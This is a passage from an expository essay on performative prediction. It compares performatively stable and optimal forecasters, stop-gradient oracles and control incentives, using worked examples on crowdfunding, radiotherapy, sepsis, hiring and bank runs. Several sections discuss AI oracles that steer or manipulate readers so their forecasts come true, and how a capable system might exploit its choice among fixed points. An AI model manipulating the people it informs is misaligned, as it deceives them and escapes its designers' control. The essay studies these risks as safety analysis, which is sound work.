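Only the comparison that Oesterheld and colleagues chose favors the honest website. Jagadeesan and colleagues used the comparison in the middle row in 2022, which requires a forecaster to find the performatively optimal report. The third also rewards steering, though it seems natural because people often judge forecasts in hindsight. A forecaster that knew every outcome would earn one point per campaign whatever happened, so the website could reduce its regret only by raising its own total score. A developer who trains a model to have low regret could therefore get an honest forecaster or a manipulative one, depending on which comparison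 defines regret.

### How much an honest report is worth

Honest reports can help decisions because readers may be unable to learn to correct for exaggerated ones. The correction can be impossible without knowing f, and Oesterheld and colleagues assume that readers don't know f.

Suppose the website forecasts many campaigns whose fixed points differ but whose chances all rise by half a point for each extra point in the forecast. Under the quadratic score, the optimal report is 100% for every campaign with a fixed point above 50% and 0% for every campaign below that. After a report of 100%, the true chance of success can be anywhere from just over 75% to 100%, so even backers who know that the website exaggerates can't tell a fairly safe campaign from a certain one. The stable website would report a different number for each fixed point, and every number would be correct.

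Honesty is also useful in practice, because if a system reliably reports fixed points, people could choose to consult it only on questions that have a single fixed point with acceptable consequences. This precaution would not work with a system that might report something other than a fixed point.

Still, the premise holds only if all else is equal. In the first version of the collision example, the exaggerated reading prevented most of the crashes that would have followed the honest one. The choice of report changed what happened, so the more accurate one was less useful. An honest report also describes only what happens once people have read it. The stable bank model's forecasts were correct, but they didn't show how many people would have repaid if the bank had given everyone the same score.

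### Influence without an incentive

The bank example also shows that a predictor with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Each time the bank refitted its model, it took the latest repayment data as given and did not choose the model for its effect on borrowers, but each new model still changed how many of them repaid.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make the distinction precise in *Agent Incentives*. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and special nodes mark an agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it maximises. They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it could change its utility by choosing how its decision affects X, separately from everything else the decision affects.

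In the crowdfunding example, the optimal report of 100% would score much worse if campaigns succeeded only as often as they do after a report of 70%. A website that aims at optimality therefore has a control incentive on the campaign's success.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to the utility. For an optimising forecaster, the chain runs from the report to the readers, then to the outcome, and then to the score. The stop-gradient breaks this chain. A candidate report still affects real readers if the website publishes it, but the learner scores it against outcome probabilities that the report cannot alter. No chain runs through the real outcome to the score that the learner maximises, so there is no control incentive on the outcome.

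This supports the second step of the argument, but Everitt and colleagues state a limit. Their definition of a control incentive excludes side effects, even if every optimal policy affects the variable in the same way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that intention requires the same chain, so an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies between its decision and its utility. By that standard, a forecaster that aims at stability does not intend its effects on readers, however large they are.

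Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) address the separate question of whether unintended effects are safe in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They train agents to ignore any benefit that comes through a "delicate" part of the world, such as people's political views. A part is delicate if designers can't easily specify what they want for it and deliberate manipulation can easily do harm. To calculate the agent's reward, they replace the real state of the delicate part with the state it would have had under some default behavior.

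In their simplest test, an agent earns a reward for reaching an ice-cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. The modified agent's reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. However, if the person falls into the river by accident, the modified agent takes the short route. A forecaster that aims at stability is similar. It has no reason to push the outcome in any direction, but once its forecast has moved the outcome, it fits its next forecast to the new situation.

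The method makes agents safe only if the delicate part of the world can withstand influence that nobody intended. Farquhar and colleagues call this property "stability", which differs from performative stability. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They think people's political beliefs may be like this, since most people already cope with influences from many directions, but they also say that this kind of stability is hard to prove.

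Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever topics the service showed them. The service trained a population of recommenders and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best, which favored recommenders that had made their users more predictable. When the researchers changed the selection so that it no longer rewarded this, users' preferences drifted less across 100 runs, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but the drift didn't stop. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

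This simulation is the best evidence here against assuming that a predictor is safe because it has no incentive to steer, although its designers chose how users would react. Part of the drift came from accuracy itself, which a predictor aiming at stability also aims for.

Some researchers would therefore define incentives more broadly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) counts accidental side effects as incentives for influence, and notes that the narrower definition assumes side effects are generally less harmful. Under the broader definition, a stable forecaster whose training reliably leads it to shift opinions would have an incentive for influence.

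The narrower definition still captures an important difference in how forecasters use knowledge of their readers. An optimising forecaster can use what it learns about its readers to find reports that move them in whatever direction raises its score, while a stable forecaster uses it only to predict what they will do. The stable forecaster's side effects may be harmful, but it doesn't search for ways to make them larger.

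### Searching for a fixed point

That last advantage depends on how the forecaster finds its fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson warn that an oracle with a stop-gradient may still optimise outcomes to find fixed points, which could have bad consequences.

For example, suppose the crowdfunding website writes a sentence of commentary with each forecast. A system that searched for any number and sentence that together would make the forecast accurate could choose a sentence that makes backers follow the forecast exactly. Every number would then be a fixed point, so the search could stop at any of them. The published forecast would be honest and performatively stable, but the system would have chosen the sentence for its effect on backers. A learner that treats outcomes as fixed has no such reason to prefer one sentence over another, because the sentence doesn't affect how well the number fits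 outcomes that have already happened. Checking that a published forecast is stable therefore cannot show whether the system steered to reach it.

The claim that the choice among fixed points serves no goal has the same weakness. With the stop-gradient, Oesterheld and colleagues expect the choice to depend on where training starts and on details of the procedure. Heitzig objects that any rule for choosing gives the system discretion, which a capable system could learn to use for its own ends. But it would need some training signal to learn this from. In Heitzig's design, a network predicts what would follow each possible report, and a separate search picks the report. The network is graded only on accuracy as long as no gradient flows back to it from the search's choice. The fifth step of the argument needs that condition too, and even if the condition holds, a choice that serves no goal can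 still have bad results.

### Predictors that cannot influence the outcome

Neither group of researchers presents stability as the safest option. Treutlein and Hudson write that the safest oracles would make predictions only about parts of the world that they cannot influence. Among oracles that do have influence, they prefer stop-gradient oracles, because these report their true beliefs and do not optimise their choice of fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues say that, ideally, a superhuman oracle would not think about how to influence the world at all. Failing that, they would want it to choose good fixed points over bad ones, which would require a standard for telling them apart.

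This ranking follows from the derivative. If the forecast has no influence, f′(p) is zero everywhere and the steering term disappears under any training method. The only fixed point is then the true answer, so the system has no others to choose from. It also doesn't matter whether the part that writes the report foresees how readers will respond, because their response cannot affect its score. A stop-gradient offers these protections only while the system keeps ignoring the influence it has.

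## Stable predictions that harm people

A predictor with no incentive to steer can still be a poor choice. Critics of stability object that a stable model can have a high performative risk, so it performs poorly by its designers' own measure, and that its forecasts can leave people worse off. These objections need separate answers, because a model can have the lowest possible loss while the people it describes do badly.

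### Retraining that ends at the worst model

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk of all. The outcome is a single number z, and deploying a model with parameter θ sets it to εθ. The loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. If z is held fixed, the loss is lowest at θ = z. A developer who deploys θ = 1 therefore observes z = 0.75 and refits the model to θ = 0.75. That model produces z = 0.5625, which becomes the next θ, and so on towards 0, the only stable point. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives

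PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ²,

which is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at the two ends of the range.

| Model | θ | Outcome it produces | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployed | 1.000 | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| After one refit | 0.750 | 0.563 | −0.141 |
| After two refits | 0.563 | 0.422 | −0.079 |
| After three refits | 0.422 | 0.316 | −0.044 |
| Stable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each refit lowers the loss on the existing data, but deploying the refitted model raises it. On the data that θ = 1 produced, the refitted model has a loss of −0.281, compared with −0.250 for the old model. Deploying the refitted model shrinks the outcome, and its loss rises to −0.141.

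Retraining can settle on the worst model even when predictions don't have overwhelming influence on outcomes. In this family of problems, retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, which is 1 here, and the stable point is the worst model whenever ε is above half of γ/β. The guarantee that stable and optimal models lie close together doesn't rule this out, because here it only places them within 1.5 of each other, and every model in the range is within 1 of the stable one. If θ can take larger values, the gap in risk between the stable and optimal models can be arbitrarily large.

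However, the stable model in this example predicts perfectly. The loss can be rewritten as

½(θ − z)² − ½z².

The first part is ordinary squared error, and the second rewards any outcome far from zero. A model without influence can't change the second part, so it makes no difference whether the designers include it. If the model has influence, the second part rewards it for moving the outcome. The stable model predicts 0 and the outcome is 0, while the model with θ = 1 is off by 0.25 and has a lower performative risk only because it pushes the outcome to 0.75. Under squared error alone, the performative risk would be 0.03125θ², and the stable model would be the best available.

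An investor whose trades move prices could face the same problem. Let θ be the size of a trade, z the resulting change in price, and θz − θ²/2 the profit after costs. An investor who keeps matching the trade to the last price change ends up not trading. The optimal investor buys or sells as much as possible because the trade itself moves the price. Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner needs to anticipate its own effects instead of retraining until it settles. But a learner that anticipates its own effects can use them to steer outcomes, which was the original worry.

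### Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

Perdomo makes a similar criticism using squared error as the loss, which does not separately reward moving the outcome. The result concerns calibration, the usual standard for probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast. Stricter versions also require this within groups, such as smokers or people over 60.

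In Perdomo's version, each test is a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p. A predictor passes if c(x, p)(y − p) averages close to zero, where y is the outcome. For yes-or-no events and squared loss, Perdomo proves that a predictor is stable against a set of rivals if it passes one test built from its own forecasts and one built from each rival's. If it passes these tests, its loss can be compared with each rival's as if the outcomes were drawn from the predictor's own probabilities. No rival can then beat it on those data, because expected squared loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

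Perdomo also proves that an algorithm can always find such a predictor efficiently if it is allowed to randomise its forecasts. Earlier methods for reaching stability worked only if outcomes responded gradually to the forecast. That excluded many ordinary cases, such as a school whose counsellors help every pupil below a cut-off.

The same paper then shows how weak these guarantees can be. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is a fixed point, because the influence map jumps from 51% to about 49% as the forecast passes 50%. But a predictor can mix two forecasts. Half the time it forecasts 50%, and the event happens 51% of the time. The other half it forecasts 50.1%, and the event happens 49.1% of the time. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%.

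A test that treated 50% and 50.1% as entirely different forecasts would detect the one-point errors. Perdomo's theorem covers tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and these give nearly the same result for two forecasts that are close enough. As the gap between the forecasts shrinks, the predictor passes every such test to any desired precision and is stable against every rival. But it always forecasts about 50% for an event that happens about half the time, so it explains none of the variance in outcomes. Its squared loss is about 0.25, the worst performative risk of any forecast in this problem. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have a loss of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% or 99% of the time, respectively.

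Here too, a predictor gets the better score by controlling the event. The stable predictor leaves the event at roughly even odds, so its forecast is a poor guide to what will happen, but a designer should expect that after ruling out forecasts chosen for their effects.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

A model can harm people even when it predicts well by every usual measure. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the hospital to treat fewer patients. The hospital decides to keep treating only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

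Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them worse forecasts and the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is treating the patients who gain nothing from it and withholding it from those who would benefit. The untreated patients die sooner than before, which makes the model look even better at telling the two groups apart.

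This example is invented, but doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid aggressive treatment of patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under the treatment policy based on the model than under the previous policy. They call a model self-fulfilling if its discrimination stays the same or improves after deployment. They measure discrimination by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the predicted outcome received a higher forecast than one who did not, with ties counting as half.

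Their main result is that a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling in a very simple setting. Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The new model divides patients by one yes-or-no feature, and doctors now treat only the group with the higher forecast. If the model forecasts survival and treatment harms neither group, the model is always self-fulfilling. Whether it is harmful depends on the old policy. If doctors used to treat everyone, they stop treating the group with the poorer outlook, and the model is harmful if that group was benefiting. If doctors used to treat no one, they start treating the group with the better outlook, which can only help.

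A rising AUC therefore means opposite things in the two cases, and the model's accuracy on past patients does not show which case applies. This matters to regulators because, as van Amsterdam and colleagues point out, monitoring guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focuses mostly on predictive performance.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated what would happen across many combinations of assumptions. They let treatment multiply or divide the odds of the outcome by up to 2.5, and varied how much the effect differed between the groups. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects or large differences between groups. They also appeared when treatment helped one group and hurt the other, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The calculations can't show how often such models occur in hospitals, because the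 researchers chose the values instead of estimating them from patients.

### From one deployment to a stable forecast

An improved AUC does not make a model stable. AUC measures only whether forecasts rank patients correctly, whereas stability requires the forecasts to fit the data that follow. The study also covers a single deployment with no retraining. To see what stability adds, suppose, purely for illustration, that:

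- the hospital used to treat everyone, and 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours lived for six months;
- only 20% of patients with fast tumours would have lived that long without treatment, while treatment makes no difference to slow tumours;
- the hospital now requires a survival forecast above 50% before it gives treatment.

A model fitted to the old records forecasts 60% survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. The hospital stops treating fast tumours, and survival in that group falls to 20%. If the groups are the same size, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, but the forecast of 40% is now twice the true rate. Retraining corrects it to 20%. The hospital still withholds treatment and survival stays at 20%, so further retraining doesn't change the forecast.

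The forecast of 20% is honest, performatively stable and the only fixed point for these patients. It is also performatively optimal, since no other forecast has a lower expected squared loss.

| Forecast for fast tumours | Treatment | Six-month survival | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 20% | 0.160 |
| 40% | No | 20% | 0.200 |
| 51% | Yes | 40% | 0.252 |
| 60% | Yes | 40% | 0.280 |

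Out of every 100 patients with fast tumours, 20 who would have lived for six months under the old policy now die sooner. Switching from stability to optimality would save none of them. Under the hospital's rule, they would be treated only if the forecast overstated their chances by more than 10 points, and a predictor aiming at either target would not make such a forecast. The harm comes from using a forecast of survival to decide who gets treatment, when the decision should depend on how much difference treatment makes.

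Retraining does make the harm harder to notice. Before the refit, the gap between a forecast of 40% and a survival rate of 20% might have prompted someone to investigate. Afterwards, the forecast matches the records exactly. This match is poor evidence of a good policy, as a related theorem by van Amsterdam and colleagues shows. In their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it makes no difference to outcomes, either because no patient's treatment changes or because treatment changes only for patients it doesn't affect. A stable model that has changed anyone's survival must therefore disagree with the records from before its deployment, and the disagreement looks the same whether survival rose or fell.

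*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle in a hypothetical intensive care unit. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore denies such patients ECMO, and they die. When developers retrain the model on these results, its forecast falls to 0%. The researchers add that ECMO might meanwhile improve enough to save such patients, but nobody would notice because none of them receive it.

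*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced could partly relieve the concern, though it would leave the model with less data to learn from. Discounting these outcomes would prevent the fall from 9% to 0%, but 9% is already too low for ECMO. In the radiotherapy example, it would keep the forecast for fast tumours at 40%, which is still below the hospital's cut-off and no longer matches what happens. Discounting helps only those patients whose forecast would otherwise have been pushed below the cut-off by the distorted data. The paper's other suggestion, to look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, is more useful here because their survival could show that the treatment works.

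### When the two targets treat patients differently

Stability and optimality favour the same forecast for the radiotherapy patients only because of the survival rates in that example. Suppose 55% of treated patients with fast tumours survive instead of 40%, with everything else unchanged. A model fitted to the old records forecasts 55%, the patients keep their treatment, and 55% survive. Retraining changes nothing, so the forecast is stable (although 20% would be stable as well). The optimal forecast is still 20%, with a loss of 0.160 compared with 0.248 for the 55% forecast, because deaths are easier to predict among untreated patients. If the hospital used the optimal forecast, 35 more of every 100 patients would die than if it retrained from its old records.

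The comparison can also reverse, particularly when a forecast of a bad outcome leads people to help. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, so many of the predicted emergencies never happen and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk.

Suppose that 80% of a group of such patients would develop low blood pressure without treatment and 20% with it, and that clinicians treat anyone whose forecast risk is above 40%. If the forecast is 80%, the clinicians treat the group, and 20% develop low blood pressure. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 20%, so the clinicians stop treating, and the rate returns to 80%. No single forecast is stable, and clinicians leave the whole group untreated under every second model.

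The kind of randomised predictor that Perdomo studies would end this cycle by giving a randomly chosen third of the patients a forecast of exactly 40% and the rest a forecast just above that. Only the second group would be treated, so 40% of all the patients would develop low blood pressure, as forecast. This predictor is stable and passes the continuous calibration tests as closely as desired, but it withholds treatment from a third of the patients at random. The optimal predictor forecasts slightly more than 40% for everyone. That overstates the risk by about 20 points, but every patient gets treatment, and the expected loss is about 0.20 instead of 0.24.

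Neither performative stability nor performative optimality takes account of how the patients fare. Both kinds of forecast can harm them, but only an optimal forecast can be chosen because the harm makes the outcome easier to predict.

### Groups that lose out

A model that is good for people on average can still be bad for some of them. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two small examples. Its framework extends the basic influence map by letting the next population depend on the current one as well as on the deployed model. A stable solution is then a model and a population that no longer change each other.

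In the first example, a service has two groups of users. It makes one prediction θ for everybody, but the right answer is 1 for group a and 0 for group b. Group a starts with 70% of the users, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.7. The loss is then 0.09 for group a and 0.49 for group b. Users drift away from a service that works badly for them, and in each round group a's share grows by a tenth of the difference between the losses. That share rises from 70% to 74%, then to 78.8%. Each refit moves the prediction closer to 1, which drives away more of group b. After six rounds, all the remaining users belong to group a.

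The final model predicts 1 for a population in which 1 is always right, so its loss is zero. No accuracy-based target could do better in the long run, and a predictor that optimised its long-run loss could not reduce it by winning group b back. *When Predictions Shape Reality* classes this as a sampling feedback loop, in which some populations shrink or vanish from the training data. Developers who look only at the model's error on current users will not notice that people have left.

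In the second example, people such as job or university applicants can improve how they look to a decision-maker. Scores in each of two groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the half of each group with scores of at least 0.5 are truly qualified. Group a makes up 70% of the population and can raise its scores by 0.2θ, where θ is the threshold for acceptance. Group b can raise its scores by only 0.01θ. The decision-maker starts with a threshold of 0.5 and keeps adjusting it to maximise overall accuracy.

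The threshold follows group a's inflated scores because group a is the majority. It settles where θ = 0.5 + 0.2θ, at θ = 0.625. At that threshold, the decisions are right for everyone in group a but for only 88% of group b. All the mistakes are rejections of qualified people in group b, whose scores fall between about 0.506 and 0.625. They make up nearly a quarter of the qualified people in the group.

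Optimality does not help group b here either. If the decision-maker accounts for how both groups respond, the overall error rate for thresholds up to 0.625 is

0.7(0.5 − 0.8θ) + 0.3|0.5 − 0.99θ|,

and it reaches its minimum at 0.625. A threshold of about 0.505 would be exactly right for group b, but it would misjudge almost 10% of the much larger group a. The unfairness comes from counting every error equally when one group is more than twice the size of the other.

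These examples are deliberately simple and don't show how large such effects are in practice, but they do show that a developer can't assume familiar fairness methods will solve the problem. Jin and colleagues find that common methods, such as penalising differences between the groups' losses or giving disadvantaged groups more weight, can stop retraining from converging. They design alternatives that reduce the disparity while keeping retraining stable.

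### How far the defence succeeds

Defenders of stability can reply that they never promised good outcomes. Miller and colleagues note that stable models were studied mainly to avoid constant retraining. Treutlein and Hudson later gave stability a role in AI safety, but they say only that a stop-gradient oracle could be safer if its fixed points are safe. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise write that fixed points are "not all one might care about". On this view, aiming at stability limits what the predictor has an incentive to do, and someone else has to make sure that honest forecasts lead to acceptable results.

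This answers the complaint about high performative risk well. In both constructions, the stable model does worse because it does not gain from moving the outcome, and the safety argument requires designers to give up that gain. They can lose a lot of performance if they wanted the predictor to influence events, but the examples do not show that the predictor has any hidden incentive to manipulate people.

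The reply also answers part of the complaint about harm. The radiotherapy patients and the rejected applicants would fare no better under optimality, so their cases are a reason not to judge models by average accuracy, but not a reason to prefer either target. When 55% of treated patients would survive, the optimising predictor is clearly more dangerous. In the sepsis example, stability does harm patients, but the optimal forecast helps them only because of where the clinicians' cut-off happens to lie.

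The reply fails if "safer" means that people are less likely to be harmed. The harm in these examples is also worse than a random side effect because it falls repeatedly on the same patients, and each round of retraining produces records that seem to justify it. The model's lack of an incentive to steer outcomes is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to trust it.

Using a stable predictor only where its single fixed point is desirable would have prevented the harm in the radiotherapy example, where the only fixed point is 20% and the hospital withholds a treatment that works. But the hospital would have to recognise this in advance, and its old records contain no untreated patients. After deployment, its new records contain no treated patients with fast tumours. The hospital can't learn what the treatment does for these patients from either set of records alone, and comparing the two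 could mislead if anything else changed in the meantime. van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares how long their patients live with how long other caregivers' patients live.

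## Many stable points and how one of them gets chosen

The hospital that withheld radiotherapy had only one possible stable forecast. But a forecast that helps bring about what it predicts may have several stable values. Each is accurate once published, and each leads to a different state of the world. All of them are stable, so which one people get depends on where the learner starts, how it learns and who can interfere with it.

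### Why a public forecast can come true

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public forecast of prices would still come true. Simon asked the same question about elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect).

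Their answer has a simple proof when the forecast is a single number, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present as a drawing. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. Because outcomes stay between 0 and 1, the curve of the influence map starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge. If the curve is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to any finite number of outcomes.

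The proof depends on continuity, and some social scientists doubt that people's reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel, who concluded in 1995 that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Cut-offs like those in the earlier hospital and school examples are the clearest problem, because a tiny change in the forecast can reverse a decision. The combined response of thousands of readers with different cut-offs may still be nearly smooth, but jumps are more likely when one institution acts on the forecast.

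*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

The slope of the influence map limits how many fixed points there can be. Between any two fixed points, the outcome rises by as much as the forecast, so the average slope is 1. If the outcome always changes by less than the forecast does, there can't be a second fixed point. There is also only one if the map is continuous and the forecast is self-defeating, meaning that the outcome falls as the forecast rises. This holds however strong the influence is, because a falling curve crosses the line where outcome equals forecast only once.

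For whole models, Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the feedback by

ρ = εβ/γ,

where ε is again the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ is the curvature of the loss, and β bounds how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining leaves at most a fraction ρ of the remaining distance to it. In the credit example, each refit left 30% of the distance.

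Weak influence guarantees a single stable model, but the choice between stability and optimality then hardly matters. People would most want the guarantee for a widely trusted forecast of a self-reinforcing event, where the forecast's influence may be too strong for the guarantee to apply.

### A bank run with three honest forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a forecast p is

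f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three are fixed points. The newspaper could honestly announce either 10% or 90%. If it announces 10%, most depositors stay calm and a run happens 10% of the time. If it announces 90%, enough of them rush to withdraw that a run happens 90% of the time.

Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, gives them all the same forecast, and each month replaces that forecast with the share of banks that had a run. If the forecast starts at 55%, it drops to 45% after five months and 22% after ten, and settles at 10%. If it starts at 65%, it rises to 72% after five months and 83% after ten, and settles at 90%.

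The 60% forecast is a tipping point. The slope of f there is 1.225, so a forecast one point away from 60% is followed by one about 1.2 points away. Retraining could stay at 60% only if the newspaper started exactly there and its data contained no chance variation. At 10% and 90% the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so small errors shrink. This situation can arise without overwhelming influence, since the slope is above 1 only for forecasts between 30% and 77% and never reaches 1.25.

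A forecaster that maximised the quadratic score would choose none of the three fixed points.

| Forecast | Chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The optimal forecast is 100%, after which 94.6% of the banks have runs. The best low forecast is about 3%, but it scores worse because no forecast can push the chance of a run below about 8%. The optimiser therefore causes a panic, which is slightly easier to predict than calm.

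Restricting the optimiser to honest forecasts would stop it from exaggerating, but it would still be indifferent to whether there is a panic, because the quadratic score gives 10% and 90% the same value and only 60% a lower one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, a fixed point that is a weighted average of others always scores worse than at least one of them, so the optimiser is still drawn to the outermost fixed points when there are more than two outcomes.

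### The learning procedure matters too

A correct forecast can exist without being reachable by trial and error. In the bank example, the 60% forecast is correct, but corrections lead away from it. Grunberg and Modigliani explained in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that their theorem proves only that a correct forecast exists. They called it a tempting mistake to read the theorem, as the philosopher Roger Buck had, as describing a forecaster who keeps adjusting to the public's reaction until the forecasts converge and match events.

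Whether corrections converge depends on how large they are. Treutlein and Hudson compare full retraining, which replaces the forecast with the observed probability, with gradient updates, which move it only part of the way. Full retraining converges from nearby starting points if the slope at the fixed point is between −1 and 1. Small enough gradient updates need only a slope below 1, so they can also converge when forecasts are strongly self-defeating.

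For example, suppose a website forecasts the chance that a beach car park will fill up, and a high forecast keeps drivers away. The fixed point is 50%. Between 20% and 80%, each extra point in the forecast lowers the true chance by 1.5 points, and outside that range drivers react no further. A website that starts at 60% and retrains fully each time will next forecast 35%, then 72.5%, then about 16%, and after that will alternate between 95% and 5% forever. If it moves only a fifth of the way to the retrained forecast each time, its forecasts will be 60%, 55%, 52.5% and so on, approaching 50%.

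Small steps don't help when the slope is above 1. They would only make the newspaper's forecast leave 60% more slowly.

A predictor that knows f could also solve f(p) = p before publishing anything, in which case the slopes would no longer limit which solutions it can reach. If it searched between 20% and 80% by repeatedly halving the interval, it would find 60%. If it started with the full range from 0% to 100%, it would find 10%. A routine programming choice, the starting interval, could therefore determine whether depositors panic.

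The scoring rule can also affect which fixed point the forecast reaches. With two outcomes, every strictly proper score with a smooth gradient pushes the forecast p towards f(p), so for small steps the choice of score affects only the speed. With three or more outcomes, the stop-gradient update is the gap f(p) − p multiplied by a matrix that depends on the score. Two scores can therefore move the same initial forecast along different paths, which may end at different fixed points.

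### Is an arbitrary choice safer than an optimised one?

The last step of the argument for stability was that a stop-gradient learner serves no goal by reaching one fixed point rather than another. This looks like an advantage in the bank example, where a learner that starts at 50% ends up at 10%, while the optimiser predicts that disaster is certain and disaster nearly always follows.

The result reverses if the tipping point is 40% instead of 60% and the rest of the map is mirrored to match. A learner that starts at 50% now ends up at 90%. The optimal forecast becomes 0%, and only 5.4% of the banks then have runs. The optimiser protects depositors here, but only because a low rate of runs is now easier to predict than a high one.

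Neither way of choosing takes the depositors' interests into account, so the arbitrary choice can't be expected to give better results every time. The case for it is that it should be safer over many questions and with more capable systems. Suppose an oracle's answer to some question has a thousand fixed points, all equally easy to reach, and one is catastrophic. An arbitrary choice leads there one time in a thousand. If the catastrophic fixed point is also the most predictable, a forecaster that optimises among fixed points will choose it every time, and a more capable one will be better at finding it. A more capable stop-gradient learner has no corresponding incentive to find it.

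The argument is weaker if a large share of the fixed points is bad, and nobody knows how large that share would be for a powerful oracle. Choosing a fixed point arbitrarily protects people from a predictor that would seek out rare disastrous ones, but it doesn't protect them if disastrous ones are common.

#### When history sets the starting point

Developers usually fit the first version of a model to records from before its deployment, so its starting point is near the existing state of affairs. That may be reassuring if the existing state is acceptable. But if the newspaper launched its AI just after a financial panic in which 70% of similar banks had runs, the first forecast would be 70% and retraining would raise it to 90%. The forecasts would prolong a panic that might otherwise have faded, and every month's records would confirm the forecasts.

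Dong and Ratliff, in *Which Echo Chamber?*, simulate a similar problem in hiring. A company predicts applicants' productivity from a noisy measure of it and their membership in one of two groups. Group membership is unrelated to true productivity. If the second group makes up less than 30% of those hired, fewer of its members apply in the next round. If its share is higher, more of them apply, until they make up half of the applicants.

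The researchers started with 30% of applicants from the second group and compared an initial hiring rule that favored this group with one that disfavored it. After 300 rounds of 100 applicants, the company had learned to ignore group membership in both cases. The second group was still well represented among applicants when the initial rule had favored it, but few of its members were still applying when the rule had disfavored it.

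The final hiring rule looked fair in both cases, so someone who inspected only the model would have missed the damage. The starting point had its lasting effect on the population here, whereas in the bank example it affected the forecast. The simulation shows that the effects of an early bias can persist after the bias is gone from the model, but it can't show how common this is, because its rule for how applicants respond is made up.

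#### People who can move the starting point

If the result depends on the starting point, anyone who can change that point can choose where the forecast settles. Suppose the newspaper's forecast has settled at 10%, and a speculator who would profit from a run gets it to publish a forged forecast of 65%. Runs then occur at 66% of the banks. If the newspaper refits to that month's records, its next genuine forecast is 66%, and further refits raise it to 90% without any more interference from the speculator.

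The same trick would not work for long against a forecaster that optimised over the whole range, because that forecaster would return to 100% from any starting point. This insensitivity to the starting point is an advantage of optimality, although it would do little to help depositors in this case. Because stable forecasts do depend on the starting point, well-meaning developers could also deliberately start with a low forecast. They would then be choosing the outcome, so they would need a reason to prefer one fixed point to another, and people affected by the forecast might want a say in it.

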